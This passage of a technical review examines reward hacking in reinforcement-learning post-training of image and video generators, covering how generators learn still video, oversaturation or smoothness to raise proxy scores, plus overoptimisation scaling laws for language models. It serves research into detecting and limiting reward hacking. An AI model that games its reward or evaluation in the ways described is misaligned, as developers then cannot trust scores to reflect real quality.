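The first problem arises if videos in the same group receive noise at different steps. A video might then score higher only because its noise was added at an easier step, and the group's average combines scores from easier and harder steps. Flash-GRPO instead adds noise at the same step for every video generated from a prompt, and uses different steps for different prompts.

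The second is the uneven size of the gradients, which GRPO-Guard and TempFlow-GRPO also correct on images. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the size is proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta t(1-t)/t}$, where $\Delta t$ is the positive step length. If every update covers all the steps, the imbalance stays the same across updates. With one step per prompt, the size of an update depends on which steps are sampled. Flash-GRPO divides the loss by the gradient's scaling factor to remove this effect.

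Video schedules make the imbalance worse because they take many short steps while the video is still mostly noise. LongCat-Video's schedule has a shift of 12. Under the usual formula, $t=12u/(1+11u)$, where $u$ falls evenly from 1 to 0, the first six of 16 steps only take $t$ from 1 to 0.95. At the third step, $\sqrt{\Delta t(1-t)/t}$ is about 0.009, compared with 0.32 in the middle of an image schedule with ten equal steps.

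LongCat-Video trains on these early steps. For each prompt, it picks one of the first six steps at random, adds noise only at that step, and starts all four clips from the same noise. It divides the policy loss by the gradient factor and the KL penalty by the square of that factor. It also caps the noise added in one step at a standard deviation of 0.45, a cap that all six steps would reach on the schedule above. The Meituan team reports that the reweighting made training stable and efficient.

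He and colleagues compared methods on the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1, giving each method 350 GPU hours. They scored the videos with VBench, a set of automatic measures of video quality.

| Training | Aesthetic quality | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Requested objects present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.46 | 66.79 | 97.56 | 88.84 |
| Flow-GRPO | 65.79 | 68.60 | 97.28 | 87.92 |
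| One noisy step, without the corrections | 65.92 | 65.96 | 98.46 | 88.15 |
| Flash-GRPO | 66.43 | 68.28 | 98.70 | 90.00 |

Flash-GRPO leads on three of the four measures, though by small margins. The runs stopped after equal compute, not at convergence, so Flow-GRPO might have improved further with more training. Subject consistency, which measures how similar the subject looks from frame to frame, needs careful interpretation because it rises if the subject moves less, and this comparison doesn't include the amount of movement.

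Flash-GRPO starts the videos in each group from different noise, which DanceGRPO found to cause reward hacking. Because only one step is noisy, much of the difference in reward between two videos must come from their starting noise rather than from the step that the update reinforces. The effect of the starting noise averages out over many groups but makes each update less precise. He and colleagues still report stable training, so DanceGRPO's problem may have come from its particular generator, reward or gradient scaling.

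The post-training study by Xue and colleagues applied Flash-GRPO's two corrections to an unnamed internal generator, without a KL penalty. Its four rewards covered the look of the whole video, the look of single frames, motion, and agreement with the prompt. Human artists compared the results, and the overall preference score improved by 31%. The gains were largest in visual and motion quality. Prompt match improved modestly, which the researchers attribute to an inaccurate reward model for text. They don't state how many artists or prompts they used. The evaluation supports the recipe as a whole but doesn't compare it with MixGRPO.

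### How a correct frame score can favour still video

A reward built for images can encourage still video even when it scores every frame correctly. If sharp frames score 10 and frames blurred by a fast turn score 8, a clip with 30% blurred frames averages 9.4, while a clip that repeats one sharp frame averages 10. Tests on images would never reveal this weakness because an image has no motion to lose.

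The Meituan team saw it happen under GRPO. Training on HPSv3 alone pushed the videos towards being static, so LongCat-Video combines four rewards with equal weights:

- HPSv3 averaged over all frames, using the fixed prompt "A high-quality image", to measure appearance
- HPSv3 with the video's own description, averaged over only the best-scoring 30% of frames
- a motion score from a version of VideoAlign that the team fine-tuned on its own labels
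- a prompt-match score, also from a fine-tuned VideoAlign

In the example above, the second score would be 10 for both clips, so it would no longer penalise the turn. The first score still would, and the motion score would have to outweigh that penalty. The motion model had also learned to score certain colours higher, so the team trained it on greyscale video and converts every clip to greyscale before scoring it. With greyscale training, the model's error on held-out data began to rise later in training, a sign of less overfitting.

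LongCat-Video supports its claim that the four rewards restrain one another only with example videos and curves in which the rewards rise together. Human raters compared the finished model with competing generators on 500 text prompts, but not with its own version before GRPO. They preferred its motion to that of Wan 2.2, the leading open model in the comparison. When animating images, however, LongCat-Video scored highest of four models on visual quality (3.27 out of 5) and lowest on motion quality (3.59, against 3.80 for the best). A remaining bias towards attractive but stiff video would produce that pattern, though the model may have had this weakness before reinforcement learning.

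### A measured loss of motion

The clearest numbers come from an experiment that did not use GRPO. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the small Wan2.1 against a fixed reward model by passing the reward's gradient back through the last denoising step, much as ReFL does. The reward model scores partly noisy videos in their compressed form, so they don't need to be decoded first. In the table, dynamic degree is the percentage of test videos that an automatic check classifies as moving.

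| Training step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The number of test videos that showed motion fell from 49 to 20 out of 72, while the reward and subject consistency both rose. By step 500, the reward model scored generated videos 0.753 on average and real videos 0.554. Su and colleagues conclude that the generator had begun producing videos unlike any in the reward model's training data.

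GRPO might not fail as quickly, because it doesn't use the reward's gradient. This reward model also uses features from the generator's own network, and only the reward model's final layers were frozen, so updating the generator could change both the video and how it was scored. That can't happen with a separate reward model such as VideoAlign. The damage also varied. In another fixed-reward result from the same paper, the dynamic degree was still about 68 after 500 steps, but imaging quality had fallen to 60.

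### A reward model that keeps learning

CoRe, the method that Su and colleagues propose, retrains the reward model's final layers ten times for every update of the generator. Each round uses a generated video $\hat x$, a preferred real video $x^+$ and a worse real video $x^-$, such as one that hardly moves. With $\ell$ as the score before conversion to the range from 0 to 1, the loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{\ell(\hat x)-\ell(x^+)}\big)+\tfrac12\log\big(1+e^{\ell(x^-)-\ell(x^+)}\big)$$

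Both terms have the same form as ImageReward's training loss. The first lowers the scores of generated videos relative to good real ones. On its own, it could teach the reward model to recognise harmless traces of a generator. The second makes the model rank real videos by quality, so looking real isn't enough for a high score.

Retraining did not prevent the loss of motion when the generator's target score was still fixed at 0.9. In one such run, the dynamic degree rose to 89.7 at step 300, then fell to 19.4 by step 750. The generated videos never reached the target, so the reward kept pushing the generator toward it at every step.

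CoRe instead trains the generator to minimise $\max(0,\ \ell(x^+)-\ell(\hat x))$. This term becomes zero and stops affecting the generator once a generated video scores as high as the real one for the same prompt, which happened on 44% of steps. GRPO has no such stopping point. CoRe also trains the generator to bring the generated video's internal features closer to those of the real one, and includes the ordinary flow-matching loss on real videos, as DDRL does.

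Su and colleagues trained the generator from the same checkpoint with three versions of its objective. The dynamic degree ended at 56.9 with the fixed target and 69.4 with the relative one. Adding the pull on features raised it to between 82 and 85. They attribute this last gain to the generator copying camera and object movement from the real videos, so the gain depends on having suitable examples for each prompt.

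It is less certain that CoRe improves the videos overall. In the main ablation table, the average of six VBench measures rises from 81.4 for the original model to 84.1 for CoRe at step 600. But in the appendix, which lists every run, CoRe's two settings average only 81.0 and 81.4 at the same step. In those results, more videos move, but imaging quality falls from about 68 to 61. The evaluation uses only automatic scores, so it can't show whether people would prefer more motion with lower imaging quality.

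### Rewarding the requested camera movement

Geo-Align, which re-renders an existing video along a new camera path, has a more checkable target. A separate 3D model, MapAnything, estimates the camera's position $\hat{\mathbf t}_i$ in each generated frame, and the method compares this with the requested position $\mathbf t_i$:

$$D_{\text{trans}}=\sum_i w_i\,\|\mathbf t_i-\hat{\mathbf t}_i\|$$

A similar sum measures the error in the camera's angle. The weights $w_i$ grow over the clip because generators usually follow the path well at first and drift later.

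MapAnything estimates distances in metres, which removes one way to earn reward by moving less. If the camera is supposed to move forward two metres but moves only one, the requested and generated paths have the same shape, so a comparison that ignored scale would show no error. The estimate in metres shows that the last frame is one metre off. This reward measures only camera movement, so a street scene could follow the path exactly while its pedestrians stood still. The method therefore also needs VideoAlign's motion score, and it uses VideoAlign's visual score and HPSv3 to preserve visual quality.

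Geo-Align also uses MixGRPO's small window of noisy steps, an approach that collapsed in the post-training study. But it adds LongCat-Video's reweighting of the loss, and Li and colleagues describe the combination as highly stable. LongCat-Video and Flash-GRPO also train on very few noisy steps and correct the gradient sizes. Training on few noisy steps therefore seems workable on video if the method makes this correction.

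Li and colleagues drop the KL penalty so that the generator can learn unfamiliar camera paths, and they update only its self-attention layers. On DAVIS videos with ten kinds of camera path, the trained model scored better than the starting model on all their automatic measures of camera accuracy, geometric consistency and visual quality.

### Which image remedies have a test on video

Many of these video recipes change several things at once, which means few results isolate the effect of a single remedy. The table includes the earlier experiments by Ye and colleagues on NVIDIA's Cosmos2.5 and by Wu and colleagues on larger judges.

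| Remedy | Test on video | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty towards the starting model | Flow-GRPO on Cosmos2.5 | After 256 rounds, worse than the original at every penalty weight tried |
| Holding the model near real videos | DDRL on Cosmos2.5 | Won blind human comparisons with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO |
| Larger reward models | RewardDance, using ReFL | Same trend reported as on images |
| Several rewards | LongCat-Video | Example videos and reward curves |
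| Retraining the reward model | CoRe, using reward gradients | Automatic scores; retraining alone still lost motion |
| Shared scale for advantages | LongCat-Video | Reward curves |
| Equal gradient sizes across steps | LongCat-Video, Flash-GRPO | Reward curves and automatic scores |

Keeping the model close to real data has the strongest support, because researchers compared it directly with the alternatives. The evidence for equalising gradient sizes is also fairly good, but it concerns stable and efficient training more than reward hacking. A reward curve can't show whether dividing by the largest standard deviation prevents hacking, because the reward also rises when the model is hacking it.

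The main experiments on Pref-GRPO's win rates, GRPO-Guard's corrected ratios and GARDO's selective penalty all used image generators. GRPO-Guard should transfer most easily, because its correction needs no extra samples and video schedules make the imbalance it addresses more severe. Win rates would need more compute, because the judge has to compare every pair of videos in a group. If the judge had a slight bias towards steadier clips, win rates would also reward stillness.

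The variety bonuses in DiverseGRPO and DRIFT also come from image experiments. On video, they would need a measure that distinguishes variety in scenes from variety in movement within a scene. DreamSim compares single images, so applying it frame by frame could fail to detect that a generator makes every subject move the same way.

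## Is the reward or the training method to blame? Tests that change one at a time

A better training method might stop a generator from exploiting a flawed reward, or it might only postpone the damage. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe it as an inevitable consequence of optimising a simplified reward, not an algorithmic error. If they are right, the choice between GRPO and other training methods affects only the speed and cost of training.

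### The shared optimum and the path towards it

The pessimistic argument is that all methods that maximise the same expected reward share the same highest possible score. If HPS gives its top score to an oversaturated picture, any method that trains long enough without restraint will end up producing that picture. The GARDO paper by He and colleagues implies the same, because it formally defines a proxy reward as hackable if some model that maximises it, however trained, does worse on the true reward than the reference model.

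But real training stops before the proxy reward reaches its maximum. Suppose a generator can gain one point of proxy reward by spelling better, which adds a point of true quality, and another by enlarging the letters until they fill the picture, which removes a point of true quality. When the proxy has risen by one point, a method that learned spelling first has gained a point of quality, while one that enlarged the letters first has lost a point. At two points, both methods have made both changes, and quality is back where it started.

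Many models can also share the highest score. In the earlier example, sharp and grainy signs get equal text scores, so the training method determines which kind the generator produces.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works out an exact example with only five possible outputs. In one case, the proxy reward overrates two outputs that are rare and poor. A method that could change the probabilities freely raised the true reward to 0.67, but stronger optimisation lowered it to 0.40. A method that could change them only in limited ways ended at 0.60. In another case, the proxy overrates an output that is already common. The restriction gave no protection there, and the true reward fell to 0.04 while the proxy reward was 0.87. By this logic, a restricted method should protect better against unusual exploits, such as giant lettering, than against faults the generator already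 shows often.

A KL penalty gives methods a common target, the distribution $p^*$ described earlier, but diffusion models may not reach it. *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (2025) points out that to reach it, training must adjust the distribution of starting noise or use a special noise schedule. Suppose half the starting noises can lead only to bad images and the other half only to good ones. The ideal model would produce mostly good images, but if training doesn't change how the starting noise is drawn, half the images stay bad. Two penalised methods with different noise schedules can therefore have different optima even with the same reward.

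### Over-optimisation curves from language models

At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) traced over-optimisation from start to finish in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against each proxy with PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

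With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the independent score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets the later loss, so the score rises, peaks and then falls. Best-of-$n$ peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks.

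The two methods looked very different when compared at the same KL divergence, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model to achieve the same effect. They looked more alike when compared at the same proxy reward. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and independent scores at first, but its independent score later reached a higher peak. The reward model therefore mostly determined the curve, though the method had some effect on the height of the peak.

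Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the independent score as stopping training early, which contradicts the Flow-GRPO results on images. They warn that their result may depend on the training settings. They advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because it also rises when the model changes in ways that don't affect the reward.

Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the independent score. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model trained on medical questions reached its best independent score, 31.2%, at about step 240. That score then fell while the proxy score rose to 72%.

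Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the amount of preference data limits every method. In their model, the true quality of each answer is a separate draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain can't exceed

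$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

If $p$ is 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons from 100,000 to a million raises the limit set by the data by only 14%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, best-of-$n$ and direct reweighting of the answers both followed this law. The law supports the view that the reward is the bottleneck, but it limits only the gain, so methods could still differ in how far quality falls when training continues.

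The image experiments described here are less complete, because none of them varies the reward model's size or data while also comparing training methods. GRPO-Guard's curves show an independent score falling as the reward rises, but that score comes from other preference predictors. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) trains image generators on ImageReward with three balances between reward and KL penalty, and tracks brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness.

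### One reward, several methods

Comparing methods after the same number of training steps can be misleading. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) reports that its method needed about 700 steps to reach the reward that Flow-GRPO reached in 2,300. At step 700, Flow-GRPO would have a lower reward and might look safer because it had learned less. A fair comparison also requires the same reward functions. A table in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) lists a Flow-GRPO model trained only on PickScore beside a DiffusionNFT model trained on several rewards, so the difference in their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

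Methods that use the reward's gradient differ greatly from GRPO, because the gradient shows how a small change to each part of the image would change the score. ReFL stops at a random late denoising step, predicts the finished image from there, scores it, and passes the gradient back to the generator. DRaFT finishes sampling and passes the gradient back through the last few steps. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that going back through more than about five steps makes training unstable.

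Policy-gradient methods such as DDPO and direct-gradient methods such as DRaFT can both collapse under the same reward. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) used a predictor of aesthetic ratings as the reward, and shows images from DDPO and DRaFT at the last checkpoint before significant collapse. DRaFT doesn't use DDPO's noisy sampling or importance ratios, so a fault in those can't explain both collapses. *VARD* (2025) reports that without a KL penalty, direct-gradient methods often collapse into uniform, low-fidelity images.

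Shen and colleagues, at Tencent, developed a direct-gradient method called Direct-Align that can also train the early steps. It adds known noise $\epsilon$ to a finished image, which gives $x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\epsilon$. The network then removes only a small part of the noise, $\Delta\sigma$, and the program subtracts the rest exactly:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\Delta\sigma\,\epsilon_\theta-(\sigma_t-\Delta\sigma)\,\epsilon}{\alpha_t}$$

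Because the network's prediction counts only for that small part, the recovered image is clear even at high noise levels.

Their full method, semantic relative preference optimisation (SRPO), also changes the reward. It scores the same image with two versions of the prompt, one with wording for a desired quality and one with wording for an undesired quality, and uses the difference as the reward. If a red tint adds 0.02 to both scores, the difference stays the same, so the tint doesn't increase the reward.

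All the methods below started from FLUX.1-dev and used HPS, which SRPO applied in this relative form. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in the human evaluation, which covered 500 prompts with five annotators per prompt. The last two columns give the share of images rated excellent.

| Model | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
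| Original FLUX | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.12 | 0.678 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.20 | 0.656 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.18 | 0.636 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.22 | 0.585 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.22 | 0.668 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.12 | 0.665 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

ReFL, DRaFT and DanceGRPO ended with almost the same HPS, so comparing them comes close to holding the proxy reward constant. People rated their images about equally; with 500 prompts, differences of up to two points could be chance. None of the three improved on the original model. DanceGRPO's much lower GenEval score suggests that the training method still affects which skills get worse.

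Changing the method again, to Direct-Align, brought no overall gain in the annotators' ratings. Adding the relative reward raised the share of images rated excellent from 3.9% to 29.4%. This is the best evidence in a single study that the reward matters more than the optimiser. However, Shen and colleagues were testing their own method and implemented ReFL and DRaFT themselves. They also designed SRPO's reward to favour realism and texture, which the annotators then rated. In their tests, DanceGRPO raised HPS by only 0.008, compared with 0.068 in its own paper, although GenEval fell by about the same amount in both. The two papers may compute HPS differently.

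Another of their experiments supports the opposite view. They trained Direct-Align on PickScore using only the highest quarter of noise levels, only the lowest quarter, or all of them. Annotators compared the results on 200 prompts and marked the worst image if it was too saturated, too smooth or lacking in detail. Training on the lowest quarter, where fine detail forms, caused significantly more of these faults. The reward was the same throughout, so the choice of noise levels can affect how much reward hacking occurs. The result would be more convincing if the three models had been compared at equal PickScores.

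The matched comparisons from earlier sections also suggest that the training method matters. At similar training rewards, GRPO-Guard preserved independent scores better than its baselines, and people preferred images from GDRO and DDRL to those from Flow-GRPO. Each team was testing its own method, but all these results would be hard to explain if the reward alone determined the damage.

### Damage that earns no reward

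*Advantage Weighted Matching* attributes slow learning to the random noise in GRPO's training targets. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), at NVIDIA and the University of California, Berkeley, argue that this noise also changes style and texture at random, and that these changes build up and eventually damage the images. This suggests how two methods with the same reward could damage images differently.

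Suppose that, of all the directions in which the 65,536 numbers representing an image can change, only one affects the reward. Suppose also that an update averages 24 random changes, each weighted by its effect on the reward. The part of the average that doesn't affect the reward is then about $\sqrt{65{,}536/24}\approx52$ times as long as the part that does. Averaging over many prompts shrinks the useless part, but some of it remains in every update.

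Their alternative generates two images from the same starting noise, with small random differences added along the way. It then moves the predicted velocity at every step in the direction $\Delta R\,\Delta x$, where $\Delta x$ is the difference between the finished images and $\Delta R$ is the difference between their rewards. The update therefore always points towards the better image. When an image is good, Flow-GRPO also reinforces the individual steps whose noise made it worse.

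McAllister and colleagues report faster training, higher rewards and fewer artifacts than with Flow-GRPO. Some drift must remain, because the two images in a pair can also differ in ways that don't affect the reward. But the difference between two finished images is more likely than raw noise to be a plausible change to a picture.

This kind of damage doesn't raise the score, so it isn't reward hacking in the narrow sense. A better reward model would prevent it only by penalising it, while a less noisy update could avoid it without changing the reward. Noise isn't the only cause of lost quality. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) trained FLUX.2-klein on pairs of images chosen for text accuracy, using an adaptation of DPO called FlowDPO. FlowDPO raised text accuracy from 0.55 to 0.83, but scored lower on GenEval, UnifiedReward and HPSv3 than a gentler method that reached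 0.72. Because the two models differed in text accuracy, the comparison doesn't show that FlowDPO is worse at the same reward.

### One method, several rewards

When the training method is fixed, changing the reward usually changes both the improvement and the damage. This happened across four reward settings on Janus-Pro, and when CLIP was added to HPS on FLUX. RewardDance ran a larger test on video, using ReFL for training and varying the size of the judge that supplied the reward. It compared how well videos from the trained generator and its predecessor matched the prompt, then subtracted the trained generator's loss percentage from its win percentage. Between the smallest judge and the largest, this lead rose from 28 to 49 points for text-to-video and from 29 to 47 for image-to-video.

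A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from its own training source did not reliably predict these gains. The 4-billion-parameter model was less accurate on such pairs than the 2-billion one (65% against 69%), but it was more accurate on outside data and produced a larger gain on video. This fits the idea that a reward model has to score unfamiliar images well to be useful in training.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used GRPO to train a generator that shows a person wearing a chosen garment. The reward kept rising when it was based on listing errors, but peaked early and then declined when it was based on a rubric or a direct score. The paper plots each run's own reward on a common scale, so a decline means that the optimisation itself had stopped working. Gao and colleagues found a different pattern, in which the proxy reward rose while an independent score fell.

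*From Competition to Synergy* (2025) first checked reward models against human ratings for pictures of a given subject, then trained with different combinations of them. HPSv3 correlated best with human ratings of prompt-following, at 0.76. Training with a combination of two CLIP scores gave a final HPSv3 score of 5.24, compared with 8.17 when Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reward. The paper concludes that combining HPSv3 with a DINO-based score works better still, but in that case HPSv3 was both the training reward and the test.

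### Scores that share the same errors

That kind of overlap affects much of the evidence on both sides. PickScore and HPS both rely on CLIP, and *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) notes that the LAION aesthetic predictor also uses CLIP's image vectors. Yet *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026), which trains generators on HPS, treats PickScore and ImageReward as out-of-domain checks. Zhou and colleagues do the same for G²RPO.

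Suppose a proxy score is the sum of true quality, an error that other scores share, and an error of its own, and that these three are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Images that score 3 points above average on the proxy will then be only 1 point above average in true quality, on average. On a separate score that includes the shared error, they will average 2 points above the mean, which is twice the real gain.

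Scores that share a backbone can move in opposite directions. Ba and colleagues trained a generator for 400 steps with CLIP as the only reward. CLIP rose by 7.3% and ICT by 6.2%, but HPS fell by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. CLIP and ICT both measure agreement with the prompt, so part of their rise may reflect a real improvement in that agreement.

Scores with different biases can also miss the same fault. Shen and colleagues report that HPS favours reddish tones, PickScore purple images and ImageReward overexposed areas, but all three tend to favour smooth pictures with little detail. *AsyncDiff* (2025) reports that common preference scores reward local detail but are relatively insensitive to subtle high-frequency artifacts and faint background noise. Several scores could therefore rise together while an image becomes smoother or gains a fine grid pattern.

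In Shen and colleagues' human evaluation, people did not rate ReFL, DRaFT, DanceGRPO or Direct-Align above the original model overall, even though HPS, PickScore and ImageReward rose for all four. PickScore differed by only 0.01 between Direct-Align and SRPO, although people rated SRPO's images excellent more than seven times as often as Direct-Align's. GenEval matched the human ratings better, falling for all four methods, but it also fell slightly for SRPO.

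Automatic judges of correctness have similar problems. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared single images from the public Flow-GRPO model with the best of 16 images from the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, as chosen by a vision-language model. Bhatnagar fixed the main automatic test before generating any test images. It covered 398 new prompts and counted an image as correct only if an object detector and a different vision-language model both accepted it. Flow-GRPO led by 9.3 percentage points on this test.

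Three people then labelled the results without knowing which model had made each image. They found that Flow-GRPO led by 5.5 points in the first round and 6.5 in the second. On the first round's images, the detector alone gave Flow-GRPO nearly twice the lead that people found, and the vision-language judge gave it none. Each automated judge favoured images that a similar model had helped to produce. The detector, which resembles the reward that trained Flow-GRPO, missed more of the original model's correct images. The vision-language judge, which resembles the model that picked the best of 16, accepted more of that model's mistakes.

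Bhatnagar's results still show that GRPO taught a real skill. On prompts about position, people found a correct picture among eight images from the original model 52% of the time, while a single Flow-GRPO image was correct 92% of the time. The labellers judged correctness, which is easier to agree on than visual quality. Two of them agreed on 98 of 100 images, whereas Shen and colleagues cite 59.7% agreement for the human preferences behind HPS.

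Human comparisons of overall quality give mixed results for GRPO. Artists in DanceGRPO's own evaluation preferred its images to the original FLUX's, but Shen and colleagues' annotators did not. In the GDRO study, people chose the original FLUX for quality more often than either Flow-GRPO model. The studies used different rewards, lengths of training and questions, so they don't show whether GRPO generally makes images better or worse.

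### A matched experiment

Researchers could adapt Gao and colleagues' design to images. A large judge model, trained partly on human choices between images from generators tuned with reinforcement learning, would stand in for human raters. It would label image pairs to train two smaller reward models, one on 5,000 comparisons and the other on 500,000. Neither smaller model should share the judge's backbone.

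The team would then train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each of the two rewards with Flow-GRPO, GRPO-Guard, DiffusionNFT, FlowDPO and DRaFT, several times each. Every run would need the same prompts, guidance and trainable weights, and every method would need the same tuning budget. Ideally the team would have no method of its own to promote and would decide on its analysis in advance, as Bhatnagar did for the main test.

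The comparison would match checkpoints on proxy reward at several levels, from small gains up to the highest reward that all the methods reach. At two of those levels, people would compare images without knowing which method made them. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% would take about 800 independent pairs per comparison. Further runs would train directly on the large judge. If some methods still produced worse images at the same reward in these runs, errors in the smaller reward models could not be the reason.

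| Result as the proxy reward rises | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| All methods follow the same curve of quality, and the better reward model raises it | The reward determines the damage, and methods differ mainly in speed |
| One method reaches a higher peak, but its quality later falls as far as the others' | The method delays the damage and helps only if training stops in time |
| One method keeps its quality at proxy rewards where the others have lost theirs | The method prevents damage over that range despite the flawed reward |
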